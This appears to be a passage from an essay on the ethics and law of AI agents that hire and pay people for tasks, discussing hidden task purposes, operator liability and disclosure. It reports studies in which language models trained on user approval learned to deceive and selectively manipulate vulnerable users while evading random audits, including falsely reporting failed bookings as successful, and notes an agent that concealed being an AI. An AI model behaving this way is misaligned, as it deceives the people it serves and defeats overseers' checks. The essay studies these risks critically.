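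But a company can do all of this without AI. Foremen have long given the worst jobs to people who couldn't risk complaining, and a large employer with a spreadsheet can make the same mistake in thousands of wage packets at once. AI systems also don't always do these things. For example, an agent that offers eight dollars to whoever first photographs a station entrance is making everyone the same offer. These arguments are good reasons to regulate personalised and rapidly changing pay, whatever kind of software sets it.

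The argument about hidden purposes is more specific to AI. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers on RentAHuman see a description of the task but not the objective behind it. A human requester can also hide the objective, but still knows what it is. An agent with a broad goal, such as improving a travel guide, can break it into dozens of smaller tasks that its operator never reads, so there may be no person who knows why a worker was asked to photograph a particular doorway.

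The worker could ask the agent, but its answer may not match what led to the task. The OECD entry lists false statements about the shop's activities among Luna's faults. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that people should check an agent's work against evidence from outside the system instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. For paid tasks, the software around the agent should therefore record which goal each task serves when the agent posts it, so that the operator can answer a worker's question later.

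### Manipulation that nobody asked for

An AI designer may also learn to manipulate people without anyone wanting it to. Carroll and colleagues' distinction between a system's incentive and its intent, described earlier, allows for this in theory. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues then demonstrated it experimentally in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

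Researchers trained language models by reinforcement learning in conversations with simulated users. Some users wanted to talk about their problems, for example, and others wanted help with a booking. The models earned a reward when the user approved of the conversation, whether or not it left the user better off. They reliably learned to win approval by manipulation or deception. In the booking conversations, a model could please users by telling them that a failed booking had gone through.

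In another test, only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate. The models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with almost everyone else. Such behaviour is difficult to catch, because an auditor who read 100 conversations at random would have about a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Williams and colleagues also tried extra safety training and a second model that filtered out bad examples. These measures helped in some settings but in others led to subtler manipulation.

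Batu El and James Zou later found a similar pattern in selling. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), they trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

The users in both studies were simulated, and may have been easier to fool than real people. But a milder version of the problem has occurred with real users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had unintentionally made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

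None of these experiments involved hiring or pay, but the same thing could happen there. If a company trains a hiring agent to maximise the number of people who accept its offers, the agent will earn more reward by describing the best week's pay as typical or leaving out a fact that puts people off. An agent can withhold a fact without being told to, as Luna did when it kept quiet about being an AI for an ordinary business reason, though there is no evidence that its training rewarded it for hiding things from applicants.

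A defender could reply that people learn to manipulate in the same way. Sales staff on commission find out what works, and some of it is dishonest. But a salesman usually knows when he is lying, so his conscience may stop him, a colleague may report him and a court can ask him what he intended. If a model learns the same trick from millions of ratings, there may be nobody who intended it. It is then hard to identify a manipulator under definitions that depend on intention, such as Strudler's. Klenk's definition of manipulation as careless influence fits better because it covers an operator who rewards a system for acceptances and never checks how it gets them.

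An operator should therefore test for manipulation as well as avoid asking for it. The 2% result suggests that the operator should include people who are desperate for money or unusually trusting in the tests, and look at their results separately, because an overall average could hide manipulation of these groups.

### The operator behind the system

The case against treating AI designers as special is that a person or company always gives them a goal and a budget, and collects the benefit. An AI agent has no legal personality and owns no bank account. If the pay is unfairly low, the operator keeps the difference, and can be accused of exploitation just as if a human manager had set the rate. The ordinary duties to pay people, keep them safe and tell them the truth should also apply.

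The Andon Market case supports this view. The employee who lost the job has a legal employer, which reviewed the decision and can defend it or pay compensation. Companies are already responsible for bad decisions that managers make without the board's knowledge, and a company that replaces a manager with an AI system can hardly expect to owe its staff less.

The argument is weaker when nobody is in a position like that of Andon Labs. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines cases in which an AI agent hires people, called taskers, for work that turns out to be part of a crime. The user may be anonymous, or may have given the agent a lawful goal that it then exceeded. Several agents may also have divided the work, so that nobody can tell which instruction led to the harm. The taskers may know nothing about the crime, and the law does not recognise an AI system as having a guilty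 mind. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm caused by machines that their makers can neither predict nor control.

But victims can be compensated even when no one can be blamed. The law already makes some people pay for harm they neither intended nor foresaw, such as manufacturers of defective products. Krook proposes something similar for AI agents. Users would be strictly liable, without proof of fault, for risks that are common knowledge. Those who deliberately bypassed a model's safeguards would commit an offence of intent. Developers would be responsible for harm to the public and for risks to society as a whole. He also considers punishing the AI system itself but finds the idea impractical.

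People can also be less honest when they delegate to a machine, so an operator's presence is a weaker safeguard than the argument implies. Köbis and colleagues, in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), let people earn more by misreporting a die roll. About 95% were honest when they reported the roll themselves. When they could instead give a machine a general goal, such as more profit, without having to tell it to lie, fewer than 20% chose the honest setting. A company can likewise tell an AI agent to fill a job cheaply and avoid thinking about what it might say to applicants.

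A duty works partly by making someone think before acting, and delegation can weaken that effect even when the law is clear about who is responsible. Requiring the operator to approve the wording of each type of task would restore some of that effect. Approving every task would be safer but would remove much of the point of using an agent, and people who approve hundreds of tasks a day soon stop reading them.

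Zhu and Cai distinguish the person who gives an agent its authority from the people its actions affect. The person who authorizes the agent can usually change its instructions or switch it off. The people affected may never have agreed to deal with it, so they need separate ways to learn about a decision, contest it and obtain a remedy. A hired worker falls between the two because they agreed to do a task but have no control over the system that designed it.

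### Ten minutes in front of Porto's city hall

Pérez Colomé describes a RentAHuman listing that offered €9 for walking slowly in circles for ten minutes in front of the city hall in Porto, Portugal, and recording a video. The instructions were to respect other people and not to block traffic or entrances. The listing gave no reason for the task, and someone did it.

The pay was not obviously unfair, at €54 an hour for the walk alone or €9 an hour for someone who travelled 25 minutes each way. The listing didn't mislead anyone about what the task involved, but the walker had no idea what it was for. By contrast, in a RentAHuman listing that Krook quotes, an agent asked for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at the door of a club in Barcelona at 19:30. The job was silly, but anyone who read the listing knew what was wanted and who wanted it.

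The Porto request could have been an artwork, a way to collect videos of people walking, a test of whether workers follow instructions, or a way to see how the building's guards react to a stranger. Someone happy to help with any of the first three might refuse the last. The walker needed to know the purpose for the same reason Pokémon Go's players needed to know about drones, and this would be true whether a person or an AI agent wrote the listing.

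The listing should therefore have named the person or company behind it, given a way to contact them, and explained in a sentence what the video was for and who would see it. It should also have stated whether an agent designed the task and whether any person had approved it. The EU's AI Act generally requires that people be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Knowing that an AI had posted the listing would have been useful to the walker in Porto, but much less informative than knowing the video's purpose.

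Sometimes a requester has a good reason to keep a task's purpose secret, such as an experiment that would fail if the walkers knew what it was testing. The requester could then admit in the listing that the purpose was being withheld, name someone independent who had checked the task, and promise to explain afterwards.

If the task did harm, blame would depend on how the harm happened. A walker who carelessly stepped in front of a cyclist could be at fault like anyone else, though the requester might share the blame for choosing a dangerous spot. If the video helped someone commit a crime, a walker who knew nothing about it would probably be what lawyers call an innocent agent, and legal responsibility would fall on the person who had used them. An operator who planned the crime would be guilty whether they had hired the walker through an AI agent or by telephone.

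The hardest case is when the operator asked for something harmless, such as "try out RentAHuman", and the agent came up with the harmful part itself, so no person intended the harm. The operator should still compensate the victims, because it chose to give software money and a way to reach strangers, and it can insure against the risk more easily than they can. If the harm came from a fault in the model that the operator could not have known about, the operator should be able to recover some of the cost from the developer.

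Krook would also make taskers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. This seems too harsh for a €9 job, since the walker knows less than anyone else involved and probably has the least money. It would be fairer to hold walkers responsible only if they ignored an obvious warning sign, such as a request to carry a sealed package into the building.

All of this depends on being able to find the operator. RentAHuman holds the payment until a task is complete, so it could refuse listings from anyone whose identity it had not verified. However, 13 of the 303 listings in February offered payment in cryptocurrency, which can be harder to trace. Requesters with a good reason for privacy could give their names only to the platform. If someone was hurt and the platform could not identify who posted the task, the platform should have to pay, which would give it a strong reason to find out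 beforehand.
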